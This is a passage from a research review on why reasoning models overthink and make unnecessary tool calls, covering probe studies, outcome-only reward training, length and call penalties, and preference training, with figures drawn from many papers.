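Fan and colleagues found that the reasoning models often spotted the missing fact early but did not commit to the judgement that it was missing. They went back over the question and guessed at what the user might have meant. This is overthinking in the ordinary sense, because the models had already found the right response but kept reasoning.

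Searching increases by a similar factor. In the counts from Xie and colleagues, five models ran between 1.8 and 2.5 times as many searches on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. But while only the reasoning models wrote more when a fact was missing, the ordinary models at least doubled their searches, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, had the smallest increase of the five. Reasoning training therefore cannot be what makes models search more when there is no answer.

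A more likely cause is that a failed search gives the model a reason to try again. When asked "We has been at war for how many years?", GPT-4o-mini without search asked which war the user meant. With search, it made two searches and listed four current conflicts. The results looked relevant and contained dates, so the model had something to report, but they didn't identify who "we" were. A model thinking about a maths problem with a missing number gets no new material and can only reread the question. Some repeated searches are sensible, because a model often can't know that a question has no answer until one search has failed.

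Studies disagree on whether reasoning models are worse than ordinary models at declining unanswerable questions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies that found they were. Xie and colleagues found no such gap. Without search, o4-mini declined 52.3% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-4o-mini 53.5%, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking declined 53.3% and Qwen3-235B-Instruct 52.8%. On questions that left out needed information, the closest match to Fan and colleagues' problems, the Thinking model did better than the Instruct model, declining 31.9% against 24.2%. The kind of question may explain part of the disagreement, because a maths problem full of numbers encourages a model to calculate an answer more than an ambiguous question about Georgia does.

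### How each behaviour changes with difficulty

Reasoning gets longer as problems get harder, and the number of wasted tokens grows too. DeepSeek-R1 used 1,226 tokens on Fan and colleagues' intact GSM8K problems and 3,200 on the harder intact MATH problems. When a fact was missing, it used about 2,000 more tokens on GSM8K and about 4,100 more on MATH. Its responses were then 2.6 times their normal length on GSM8K and slightly less, 2.3 times, on MATH.

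The number of tool calls often changes little with task difficulty. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 1.98 calls on easy tasks. None of the six models tested made more than about 4,400 calls on the full set of 2,250 tasks, an average of 1.96 per task, so Llama called tools about as often on the easy tasks as on the average one. Su and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B-Instruct likewise called tools about as often on MATH500 as on the much harder AIME.

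Another pair of benchmarks shows the reverse. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) tested one agent on MATH-500, where it rarely needed outside information, and on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that often require it. The agent averaged 0.39 tool calls per problem on MATH-500 and more than twice as many, 0.93, on GAIA. Phi-4-reasoning, one of the models behind the agent, wrote 2,220 reasoning tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 2,898 on GAIA, an increase of less than a third. Even with the extra effort, the best accuracy on GAIA was 12%.

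Reasoning length seems to depend on how much there is to work out, and tool calls on whether the task looks like one for a tool. Harder maths problems lengthen the reasoning but barely change the number of tool calls, and moving from maths to research does roughly the opposite. If a single effort setting controlled both, they would have risen together. However, these totals include the thinking and calls that the tasks needed, so a shared tendency could still add some excess to both.

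## Tests of whether the model already had the answer

To test whether models think and call tools too much because they misjudge their own abilities, researchers first have to find out whether a model can answer each question unaided. Some have the model answer each question many times without help. Others train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict its answer or whether it needs a tool.

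### 1,024 attempts without a tool

Zeng and colleagues combined GSM8K with the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, 1,379 problems in all, and had each model attempt every problem 1,024 times without tools. They sorted the problems into 11 bins by the share of attempts that were correct. Each model then made eight more attempts at each problem with an optional Python interpreter, and they counted the calls to it in each bin.

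Models did not call Python only when they needed it, since their calls did not become rarer as their success rate without it rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem where that rate was above 90%, and often made none where it was below 20%. Python helped it most on problems where the rate was between 20% and 40%, and lowered its accuracy where the rate was above about 80%.

In the same team's main test, sorting problems by their success rate over only eight attempts exaggerated the harm on simple problems. The last result used 1,024 attempts, which keeps the standard error of a success rate to at most 1.6 percentage points, so sorting mistakes can explain very little of the loss.

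The figure of 2.2 calls is weaker evidence than the lack of a decline. In the paper's main test, Qwen3-8B averaged only about 0.57 calls per GSM8K problem and got 94.6% right with the tool, but another table gives 2.2 calls and 86.1% for the same model and problems. The two runs probably used different prompts or settings.

The results at the low end of the scale also rest on few problems. Qwen3-8B usually failed only 72 of the 1,379 problems in the main test, and most of the bins below 50% together contain roughly that many. Zeng and colleagues attribute the missing Python calls in those bins to hallucination, where the model wrongly treats the problem as solved. But skipping Python isn't a mistake if the model has misread the problem and a calculation wouldn't help.

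The method assumes that a model's success rate without tools measures what it knows, and that a higher rate should mean fewer calls. The success rate doesn't distinguish a quick answer from one that took thousands of tokens, so a call that saves a long calculation can look unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues also count a problem as within a model's ability if just one of the 1,024 attempts is right. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would pass that test about 64% of the time. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives no exact threshold for when to call a tool, and that results for Python and mathematics may not apply to search engines.

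### Searching for facts the model can already state

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, applied a similar test to arithmetic and factual questions. Four small models each answered every question ten times without tools. The questions were 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. A question counted as not needing a tool only if all ten answers were right. Each model then answered once more with a calculator or a search tool available.

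The table shows how often each model called the tool, calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Model | Calculator, always right unaided | Calculator, sometimes wrong | Search, always right unaided | Search, sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 76% | 18% | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15% | 30% | 34% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 26% | 21% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% | 25% | 17% | 26% |

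The third column measures how often the models searched for facts they reliably know, which the search benchmarks left out. They searched on 17% to 34% of such questions, which is a good deal of waste, but they answered most of the questions directly.

The test counts a question as not needing a tool only if the model gets all ten answers right without one. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, so the "sometimes wrong" columns include many questions it could nearly always answer. The paper therefore overstates how often models fail to make a call they need, though its count of unnecessary calls is more reliable.

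In seven of the eight comparisons, the model called the tool more often when it was less reliable without it, so its calls depended somewhat on its ability. A single model could also overuse one tool and underuse another, which a general tendency to use too many tools would not produce. Qwen3-8B's calculator errors were mostly unnecessary calls, but its search errors were more often answers from memory when it should have searched. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern.

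### Predicting the answer from inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict something about the model, such as the answer it will give. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain that information, though the model may not use it.

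Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when a reasoning model settles on an answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA that requires several steps of reasoning. At each point in a chain of thought, they predicted the final answer with a probe, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by having another language model read the text so far and report any answer reached.

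On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could find a conclusion in the text. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe had at least 90% confidence in one answer from start to finish. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model has settled on an answer but writes as if it were still working it out. They measure this as the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, with 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may also have come after it settled on an answer.

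DeepSeek-R1 reasoned somewhat differently when it had already settled on an answer, although it still continued its chain of thought. In its highly confident responses, 2.0% of steps contained reconsideration, backtracking or a claim of sudden insight, compared with 4.5% in the others.

How well a probe can predict the answer early in the reasoning depends on the model as well as the question. Boppana and colleagues found that early prediction worked better in larger models, which can recall more without working it out. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) followed their method on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs and could not reproduce the early signal. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe predicted the final answer 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. Just before the model first mentioned an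 option that it would later reject, the probe predicted that option 79.4% of the time. A probe can therefore detect what the model is about to write, even when the model has not decided on that answer.

Even on hard questions, a long stretch of reasoning at the end may be unnecessary. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that between 32% and 67% of reasoning tokens on its harder benchmarks came after the model's answer had changed for the last time. But nobody can tell which change is the last until the chain is over. These figures are consistent with the GPQA-Diamond result if the answer emerges gradually and then stays fixed.

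Forced answers alone give a similar contrast between easy and hard questions. Caldarella and colleagues forced models that reason about images to answer before writing any reasoning. On AI2D, the easier set of diagram questions, full reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points over these answers. On MathVerse, the gain was about 10 points for two models and 27 for a third.

### Does the model represent that it is right?

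A model can settle on a wrong answer, so predicting its final answer early is not enough to justify stopping. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. They split the chains wherever the model wrote words such as "wait" or "alternatively", and used the hidden state at the end of each part as the probe's input. Another language model marked the answer in each part as right or wrong.

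The standard score for such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, the scores were 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. In a separate test, a probe on the ordinary Llama model of the same size did much worse, which suggests that reasoning training strengthens the signal.

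The same model wrote about 8.5 intermediate answers per GSM8K problem and 6.9 per MATH problem, although its hidden states often indicated that it was already right. To measure the waste, the researchers stopped the reasoning once the probe's estimate that the current answer was right passed a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens and kept accuracy at 88.6%, while a threshold of 0.85 saved 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%.

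These savings are far smaller than the 78.8% that Guan and colleagues calculated in hindsight for other models on MATH500. Boppana and colleagues saved more by accepting a larger loss of accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence saved 68% of its tokens on MMLU-Redux, and stopping it at 80% confidence saved half of its tokens on GPQA-Diamond. In both cases it kept 97% of its accuracy. Their abstract gives different savings, of up to 80% and 30% respectively.

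A stopping rule learned on easy problems may fail on hard ones. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied the probe trained on GSM8K to AIME, its AUROC fell to 0.69, and its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 25 percentage points. About 71% of the model's intermediate answers were correct on GSM8K, compared with 35% on AIME. A probe trained on mostly correct answers would probably be overconfident on AIME and stop the model too soon.

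### Does the model represent that it needs a tool?

Sun and colleagues ran the equivalent test for tools on their set of easy, medium and hard tasks. They made each of six models answer without tools and labelled each task by whether the model succeeded. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Across the models, the probe had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 on new tasks.

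The scores stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 among easy tasks alone, so they don't come merely from telling easy tasks from hard ones, which contain larger numbers or invented names. The probe may still have learned which of the 15 kinds of task each model tends to fail, because the training and test tasks came from the same kinds. That would help in deciding when to call a tool, but it is not quite the same as the model recognising its own limits.

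The researchers then used the probe's prediction to choose the first sentence of the model's response, which said either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool, and let the model continue. Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. On Search-o1, a benchmark for search agents, calls fell by up to 56% with no loss of accuracy. So the hidden states contain enough information for better decisions about tool use, at least when a classifier trained on 900 labelled tasks extracts it.

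Other tests found a weaker signal. Cheng and colleagues could predict the need for a calculator moderately well in most of their models, but they could predict the need for a search only in some layers, mostly in the Llama models. Recognizing whether a sum is too big seems easier for a model than recognizing whether a remembered fact is right. The probe in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) correctly classified whether a step needed a tool 75% of the time for a GPT-OSS model and 71% for a Gemma model, with errors in both directions.

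Cheng and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the model would call the tool. In the late layers, at the last token before the response, the direction for needing a tool was almost at right angles to the direction for calling one, so a change along the first would have almost no effect on the second. They traced most of the wrong decisions to this step between recognising a need and acting on it. This finding assumes that the probe's output matches what the model recognised, so any error by the probe is counted as an error by the model.

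The decision to call a tool seems to form early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe on hidden states to predict, before the first reasoning token, whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool. The AUROC was above 0.90 in all four tests. The probe predicted what the model would do, regardless of whether it should. Its predictions at the start and end of the reasoning matched more than 80% of the time, so deliberation changed the decision in at most about a fifth of cases.

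To check that the signal influences the decision, the researchers shifted the model's hidden states by adding or subtracting the difference between the average "call" and "no call" states. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions in reasoning mode, while a direction taken from an unrelated task reversed none. The shift also usually lengthened the reasoning. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Before the shift, Qwen3-4B correctly explained that it couldn't play music. Afterward, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and made that call. Some of the reasoning before an unnecessary call may therefore also be excess, because it justifies a decision the model has already made.

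### A stopping fault or a calibration fault

If a model has information about which questions it will get right but does not act on it, the fault lies in its stopping policy, the rule by which it ends its reasoning or answers without a tool. If it lacks that information, the fault is one of calibration. On easy questions, the evidence about thinking mostly indicates a stopping fault, at least in large models. So does the evidence about calculators, which is evidence against the view of Zeng and colleagues that models call Python because they underrate themselves. Their counts fit a failure to act just as well. Calibration is probably a larger part of the problem for factual searches, where the probes did worse.

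The similarity between thinking and calculator use is some evidence for a common cause, such as the missing penalty on extra steps. But the studies used different models, questions and kinds of probe. One kind estimates whether an answer the model has already reached is right, and the other estimates whether the model will be able to produce a right answer.

The remedy depends on the type of fault. Suppose a call raises accuracy by 80 points on 20 questions in 100 and does nothing on the other 80. A model that can tell the two groups apart will drop the 80 useless calls as soon as training penalizes calls at all. For a model that can't, the average gain is 16 points per question, so it will keep calling on all 100 until the penalty passes 0.16 of a right answer, then stop altogether, including on the 20 questions where it needed the tool. A usage penalty therefore works well for a stopping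 fault, but with a calibration fault it can't remove the useless calls without also removing the useful ones. Fixing a calibration fault requires teaching the model what it knows, which Zeng and colleagues tried to do by building training examples from repeated attempts.

Knowing its own abilities better would not stop a model from searching for who will be president in 2075. The tests by Cheng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues label a question as needing a tool whenever the model fails without one, even if no tool could help. They estimate the model's chance of answering correctly without a tool, but not with one. *KbSD* (2026), a training method for search agents, checks both whether the model's unaided answers are correct and consistent and whether the search results contain usable evidence. When neither source is reliable, the model should decline to answer.

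The need for a search also changes as results arrive. A probe applied only to the original question can't show whether a third search is worthwhile after two have succeeded. *MetaRAG* therefore estimates the model's own assessment of whether it can answer after every search, and compares that with whether it searches again or answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' stopping rule for reasoning similarly makes a new estimate after each intermediate answer.

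## Training experiments that raise or lower thinking and tool calls

On easy questions, many models seem to have the information they need to stop but keep going. One explanation is that training never penalized the extra steps. If so, training that rewards only the outcome should produce needless thinking and tool calls, and adding a penalty should remove them. Several teams have tried this, though nearly all of them worked on only tokens or only tool calls.

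### Tool calls under an outcome-only reward

Zeng and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to use a Python interpreter. Each model first imitated worked examples that included tool calls, then practised on competition maths problems with a reward based only on the outcome. On AIME problems, with a limit of 16 Python calls per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 calls to 6.8. The paper's introduction gives the increase as 65%, but it is about 210%. The 65% matches a different comparison, between models trained this way and ordinary open models on simple GSM8K problems.

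To judge whether 6.8 calls were too many, the researchers estimated an upper limit on sensible use. They had each model attempt every problem 1,024 times before reinforcement learning and averaged the largest number of calls that a correct solution needed. The trained models exceeded this limit. But the limit leaves out problems that a model could never solve before training, because they have no correct solutions to count. Those problems may need the most calls, so a model that has learned to solve them could exceed the limit without wasting calls.

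The table gives accuracy and tool calls per problem on three test sets. The last column gives results for the same models after further training with a penalty on calls.

| Model | Test set | Before training | After outcome-only training | After training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | GSM8K | 60.7%, 1.5 calls | 92.3%, 2.2 calls | 92.4%, 0.3 calls |
| 7 billion | AIME 2024 | 10.4%, 1.4 calls | 40.0%, 4.5 calls | 35.8%, 2.3 calls |
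| 7 billion | AIME 2025 | 2.9%, 1.5 calls | 23.3%, 8.6 calls | 24.2%, 2.5 calls |
| 32 billion | GSM8K | 91.4%, 1.0 calls | 94.1%, 0.5 calls | 94.9%, 0.1 calls |
| 32 billion | AIME 2024 | 23.3%, 1.4 calls | 56.9%, 3.2 calls | 59.2%, 1.5 calls |
| 32 billion | AIME 2025 | 15.0%, 1.4 calls | 54.7%, 4.1 calls | 53.3%, 1.7 calls |

Outcome-only training raised both tool calls and accuracy on the AIME problems, so the added calls probably helped in many cases. On GSM8K, the smaller model called Python more often after training, while the larger one called it half as often. The larger model also became much more selective. Before training it made 1.4 times as many calls on AIME problems as on GSM8K, and afterwards it made six to eight times as many. An outcome-only reward evidently teaches a model something about where a tool helps.

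The result for the larger model may not be typical. ReTool-32B, trained with the same recipe, made 3.09 calls per simple GSM8K problem in the paper's main test, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B made 1.47. So these experiments don't establish that outcome-only training makes a large model call tools more often on easy questions.

These experiments show that such training can leave many unnecessary tool calls. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 60.7% to 92.3%, with 2.2 calls per problem. But before any of this training, the same model solved 91.6% of these problems without tools, if we combine the simple and complex problems in the paper's main test. Training mostly taught it to use Python without losing answers it could already get. After the penalty, it kept its accuracy with 0.3 calls per problem, so about 1.9 of the 2.2 calls were unnecessary.

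### Reasoning length under the same kind of reward

The best parallel on the thinking side is *CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3 base models on 40,000 maths problems. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training in answering questions. The training used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method that scores each attempt against the average of its group, here 16 attempts at the same question. The reward depended only on the outcome, and the models had no tools.

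On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model's responses grew from 304 tokens to 825, and the 14-billion model's from 391 to 736. Accuracy rose by 10.9 and 8.2 percentage points respectively, so some of the added length may have been useful. The 4-billion model's responses got shorter, from 1,712 tokens to 722, but Wu and colleagues note that repetition may have lengthened the untrained version's answers.

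They also trained a version of each model with a reward that takes length into account. The 8-billion-parameter version got 92.5% of GSM8K right with 311 tokens, while the outcome-only version needed 825 for the same accuracy, so about 514 of those tokens were unnecessary. Similarly, in Zeng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, a penalty removed most of the tool calls on easy problems without lowering accuracy.

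Outcome-only training on maths also lengthened responses to questions outside maths. On CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote 252 tokens before this training and 571 after it. The version trained with the length-aware reward wrote 139 tokens and was just as accurate. This supports the idea that a habit learned on hard problems carries over to easy ones.

Outcome-only training doesn't always lengthen reasoning. *TACLer* (2026) compares several models with R1-Qwen, which already writes long chains of thought. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL, two models trained further with reinforcement learning, averaged responses 34.1% and 20.2% shorter than R1-Qwen's on four sets of maths problems. The effect seems to depend on how long a model's responses are before training, since Wu and colleagues' base models started with short ones. Reinforcement learning may be moving both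 kinds of model toward a length that suits the training problems, which could still be far too long for GSM8K.

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning teaches models to reflect on their work but not to recognize when reflection is necessary, so they start checking too readily.

### How the update treats long attempts

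The reward is only part of the explanation, because the training algorithm also divides credit among the tokens of an attempt. One common choice, used in the original form of GRPO, is to average over the tokens within each attempt before combining attempts. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then has the same total weight as a wrong answer of 1,000, so the update discourages each token of the longer one a tenth as strongly. Similarly, it reinforces each token of a 1,000-token right answer ten times as strongly as each token of a 10,000-token one. This favours short right answers and long wrong ones, which could help explain why responses grow on hard problems, where most attempts fail. On easy questions, it should make responses shorter.

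DAPO, the GRPO variant that Zeng and colleagues used, pools the tokens of all attempts, so longer attempts have more influence on the update. According to *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), this can suppress tool use. Wrong attempts often contain more tool-call text per turn than right ones, and models tend to retry after a failed call, which makes wrong attempts even longer. Pooling gives these attempts more weight, so the update discourages tool calls in general, and the model can get worse at using tools as training continues.

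*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a related problem in models that answer questions about images and may use a tool or not. The tool-using attempts at a question all failed about 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for attempts without a tool. If the tool-using attempts fail while others succeed, the update discourages tool use. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. Training therefore gives little encouragement to use a tool on the questions where it would matter most.

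Outcome-only training can also reduce tool calls in practice. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model learning to use visual tools began at about 0.63 calls per question and settled at 0.10 to 0.12 after 250 to 300 training steps. The paper attributes the drop to the model learning to be selective. Calls would fall in the same way if training had discouraged useful calls along with useless ones, so accuracy with and without the remaining calls would be better evidence of selectivity than the number of calls.

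In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, tool calls rose threefold even though DAPO pools tokens, so the advantage of Python on competition problems must have outweighed any bias against long attempts. Tool calls thus rise under outcome-only training where tools clearly raise the success rate, and can fall where attempts with tools often fail. This agrees with the theory that a reward without penalties still discourages calls that make a right answer less likely, but not with the simpler claim that outcome-only training always leads to more calls.

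### Penalizing calls and tokens

In their second experiment, Zeng and colleagues continued training the same models with their penalty, which takes 0.05 per call off the 1 point for a right answer. One call then has to add about 2.5 percentage points when the model is nearly certain to be right, and several calls need a larger gain. If P₀ is the chance of being right without calls, k calls are worthwhile only when they raise it above

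P₀ / (1 − 0.025 × k)

To make up for the penalty on two calls, a model that is right 91.6% of the time without tools would have to reach 96.4%. Python brought the 7-billion-parameter model to only 92.3% on GSM8K, so under the penalty its best policy there was to stop calling Python. With the full 16 calls, a model that is right 30% of the time without tools would have to reach 50%. The penalty therefore still allows many calls on hard problems if they raise accuracy enough.

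Averaged over the three test sets, the 7-billion-parameter model's tool calls fell 66.7%, from 5.1 per problem to 1.7, and the 32-billion-parameter model's fell about 60%. The smaller model's calls fell 86% on GSM8K and 49% on AIME 2024, as we would expect from a penalty that is heavier on easy questions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 40.0% to 35.8%, a loss of ten correct answers in 240 attempts, which is small enough to be chance. The larger model's accuracy rose 2.3 points on AIME 2024 and fell 1.3 points on AIME 2025.

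Three further training runs of the 7-billion-parameter model in the same paper complicate this result. They used between 8 and 32 attempts per question and made 4.8, 5.1 and 4.7 calls per problem, hardly fewer than under the outcome-only reward. The paper presents them as variants of the reward with the penalty, so either they left the penalty out or the reduction depends on settings the paper doesn't identify. Their accuracy on AIME 2024 ranged from 40.0% to 53.3%, which shows how much results on 30 problems can vary between training runs.

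Length penalties show a similar pattern, with a clearer loss of accuracy on hard problems. Wu and colleagues tested a flat penalty that lowers the reward for longer responses on every question. On GSM8K, the three models wrote 44% to 56% fewer tokens than under the outcome-only reward, and their accuracy changed by less than half a point. On AIME problems from two years, all three models scored 1.3 to 4.2 points lower in each year. The penalty discourages long solutions even on hard questions that need them.

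CODA, Wu and colleagues' own method, makes the length penalty depend on a question's difficulty, measured by how many of the model's 16 attempts are right. If more than three-quarters are right, longer right answers earn less reward. If fewer than a quarter are right, longer right answers earn more. In between, length has no effect. Wrong answers earn nothing at any length. With the published settings, when all 16 attempts are right, a response of average length earns 0.90, one a standard deviation longer earns 0.85, and one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95. When only two of the 16 are right, a right answer of average length earns 1.05.

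With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter model used 62% fewer tokens on GSM8K than under the outcome-only reward and kept its accuracy. On AIME 2024, it got 29.6% right under both rewards and used almost as many tokens (8,023 against 8,077). Its average token use across all eight test sets fell by only 16%, because most of its tokens go to hard problems.

Two variations show how such a reward can fail. Doubling the penalty on easy questions shortened responses further but lowered accuracy during training. Extending the length bonus to wrong answers made responses longer but no more accurate. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes a similar risk for tools. A strong penalty early in training may keep a model from trying tools often enough to discover when they help, so it learns to avoid them altogether.

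*AdaTIR* (2026) penalizes tool calls by an amount that depends on problem difficulty. It reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way made 44.4% fewer calls on AIME 2024 than with ordinary tool training, and its accuracy was 6.6 points higher. That gain is about two of the 30 problems, but the result suggests that a model can drop almost half its calls on hard problems without losing accuracy, provided the penalty is lighter on those problems.

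*Spurious Tool Use* penalizes only the calls that its judge, GPT-5 Nano, labels unnecessary. A web search during a maths problem counts as unnecessary even if the query looks sensible. This avoids penalizing useful calls but, like a flat penalty, it works well only if the trained model can distinguish useful calls from unnecessary ones.

### Training on pairs of right answers

Preference training doesn't require choosing the size of a penalty. Researchers take two responses to the same question and adjust the model so that the preferred one becomes more likely relative to the other. Chen and colleagues used this method to shorten reasoning, and Zeng and colleagues used it to reduce tool calls. Both groups sampled many responses from the model itself, found pairs in which one response had much shorter reasoning or far fewer tool calls than the other, and trained the model to prefer that response.

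Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview on pairs of its own correct responses to each problem, with the longest as the rejected response. Using the shortest as the preferred response reduced tokens on MATH500 by 22.3%. Cutting the preferred response off after its first correct solution saved more tokens, but accuracy on MATH500 fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. Keeping one more correct solution as a check raised accuracy to 92.8% and added 315 tokens per problem, or about 17,000 tokens for each extra right answer. They adopted this version, so some repetition was worth keeping, at least on competition problems.

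Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each GSM8K training problem, then trained Qwen3-8B and ReTool-32B to prefer correct responses with zero or one tool call over responses with many. The table compares both teams' results, with each model's test sets in order of difficulty.

| Model | Test set | Accuracy, before → after | Average use, before → after | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
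| QwQ-32B-Preview | ASDIV | 96.9% → 96.8% | 742 → 382 tokens | −48.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GSM8K | 94.8% → 96.0% | 773 → 417 tokens | −46.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH500 | 93.0% → 92.8% | 2,408 → 1,331 tokens | −44.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 46.7% → 43.3% | 9,481 → 5,155 tokens | −45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 86.1% → 89.6% | 2.2 → 1.6 calls | −27% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 43.3% → 33.3% | 1.9 → 1.4 calls | −26% |
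| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 26.7% → 33.3% | 1.2 → 1.5 calls | +25% |
| ReTool-32B | GSM8K | 87.3% → 94.2% | 2.5 → 0.5 calls | −80% |
| ReTool-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0% → 53.3% | 3.1 → 1.2 calls | −61% |
| ReTool-32B | AIME 2025 | 36.7% → 43.3% | 3.1 → 2.5 calls | −19% |

Chen and colleagues' introduction reports a 48.6% saving on MATH500, but that figure matches the ASDIV row. Their results for MATH500 give 44.7%.

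QwQ's responses became shorter by nearly the same proportion on every set of maths problems, from elementary school to AIME. If training had taught it to stop once it was confident in its answer, the cuts should have been larger on the easy sets, where most of the text comes after the answer. The uniform cut suggests that it learned to write less in general. On GPQA, which isn't maths, responses were 35.4% shorter. Accuracy held up well, falling on AIME 2024 by the equivalent of one problem in 30.

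The tool results vary more. ReTool-32B dropped most of its calls on GSM8K and kept most of them on AIME 2025, which looks like better judgement about when to use Python. Qwen3-8B called Python slightly less on AIME 2024 and slightly more on AIME 2025. Its accuracy fell by the equivalent of three problems on one and rose by two on the other, so we can't say whether the training helped or hurt it on hard problems. Zeng and colleagues report a headline reduction of 82.8% for ReTool-32B, but 1,319 of the 1,379 problems in that set are from GSM8K, so the figure almost entirely reflects easy problems.

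Both methods can reduce thinking or tool calls without a penalty, but each needs an answer key to identify correct responses. They also train on pairs of responses that differ in many ways besides length or number of calls. A response with no calls may contain a longer chain of thought than one with four, and Zeng and colleagues don't report how long the preferred responses were.

### Cognitive offloading

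Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, make a stronger claim about outcome-only training. They argue that it wastes calls and also weakens a model's own reasoning for lack of practice, which they call cognitive offloading. Their remedy is a reward called OTC, short for optimal tool calls, which multiplies the reward for a right answer by a factor that shrinks as calls increase. In one version, the factor for m calls is

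cos(m × π / (2 × m + c))

where c sets how quickly the reward falls. If c is 4, a right answer keeps 87% of its reward after one call, 71% after two and 50% after four. A wrong answer earns nothing whatever the number of calls, so the model can't gain by giving a quick wrong answer.

In OTC's version for GRPO, the reward depends on how the number of tool calls in a response compares with the fewest that any correct attempt at the same question has used. This allows more calls on questions that need them. Yue and colleagues describe a similar method for reasoning, called S-GRPO, which stops a single chain of thought at several points and gives the highest reward to the earliest stop that yields a correct answer. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), the weakness of OTC's comparison is that the minimum depends on the model's own attempts. If every attempt at an easy question uses at least two calls,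 two counts as the ideal, and the reward does not discourage them.

In tests with search and code tools on Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters, OTC reduced tool calls by up to 68.3% with comparable accuracy. Wang and colleagues also report that tool productivity, the number of right answers divided by the number of calls, rose by up to 215.4%. The two figures probably reflect the same reduction, because cutting calls by 68.3% with accuracy unchanged raises that ratio by about 215%.

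*AdaTIR* disputes the claim of comparable accuracy and reports that OTC consistently lost accuracy, by 14.2% in one case. But it took OTC's results from runs that allowed three calls per problem, while its own model and the ordinary model could make only one. The different limits may explain part of the loss.

A test without tools can address the separate question of whether offloading weakens reasoning. Zeng and colleagues' main test includes one, since it measures each model first without Python and then with it. The table compares the ordinary Qwen2.5 models with the versions that learned to use Python under the outcome-only reward, combining results for simple and complex problems.

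| Model | GSM8K without tools, before → after | AIME without tools, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 91.6% → 85.8% | 15.6% → 3.7% |
| 32 billion parameters | 95.4% → 94.9% | 16.0% → 17.6% |

The smaller model became clearly worse without tools, and the larger one barely changed. This partly supports the idea of offloading, but it contradicts a footnote in which Wang and colleagues say the problem grows with model size. The smaller model may not have lost the ability to reason, since a model that habitually writes code may do so even when nothing can run it, and then have no result to use.

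Wang and colleagues also softened their claim. Their original abstract describes excessive tool calls as "hindering the development of internal reasoning capabilities". The version in the NeurIPS proceedings, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, says only that tool use "may also shift reliance" toward tools. The evidence from Zeng and colleagues' models fits the milder wording better.

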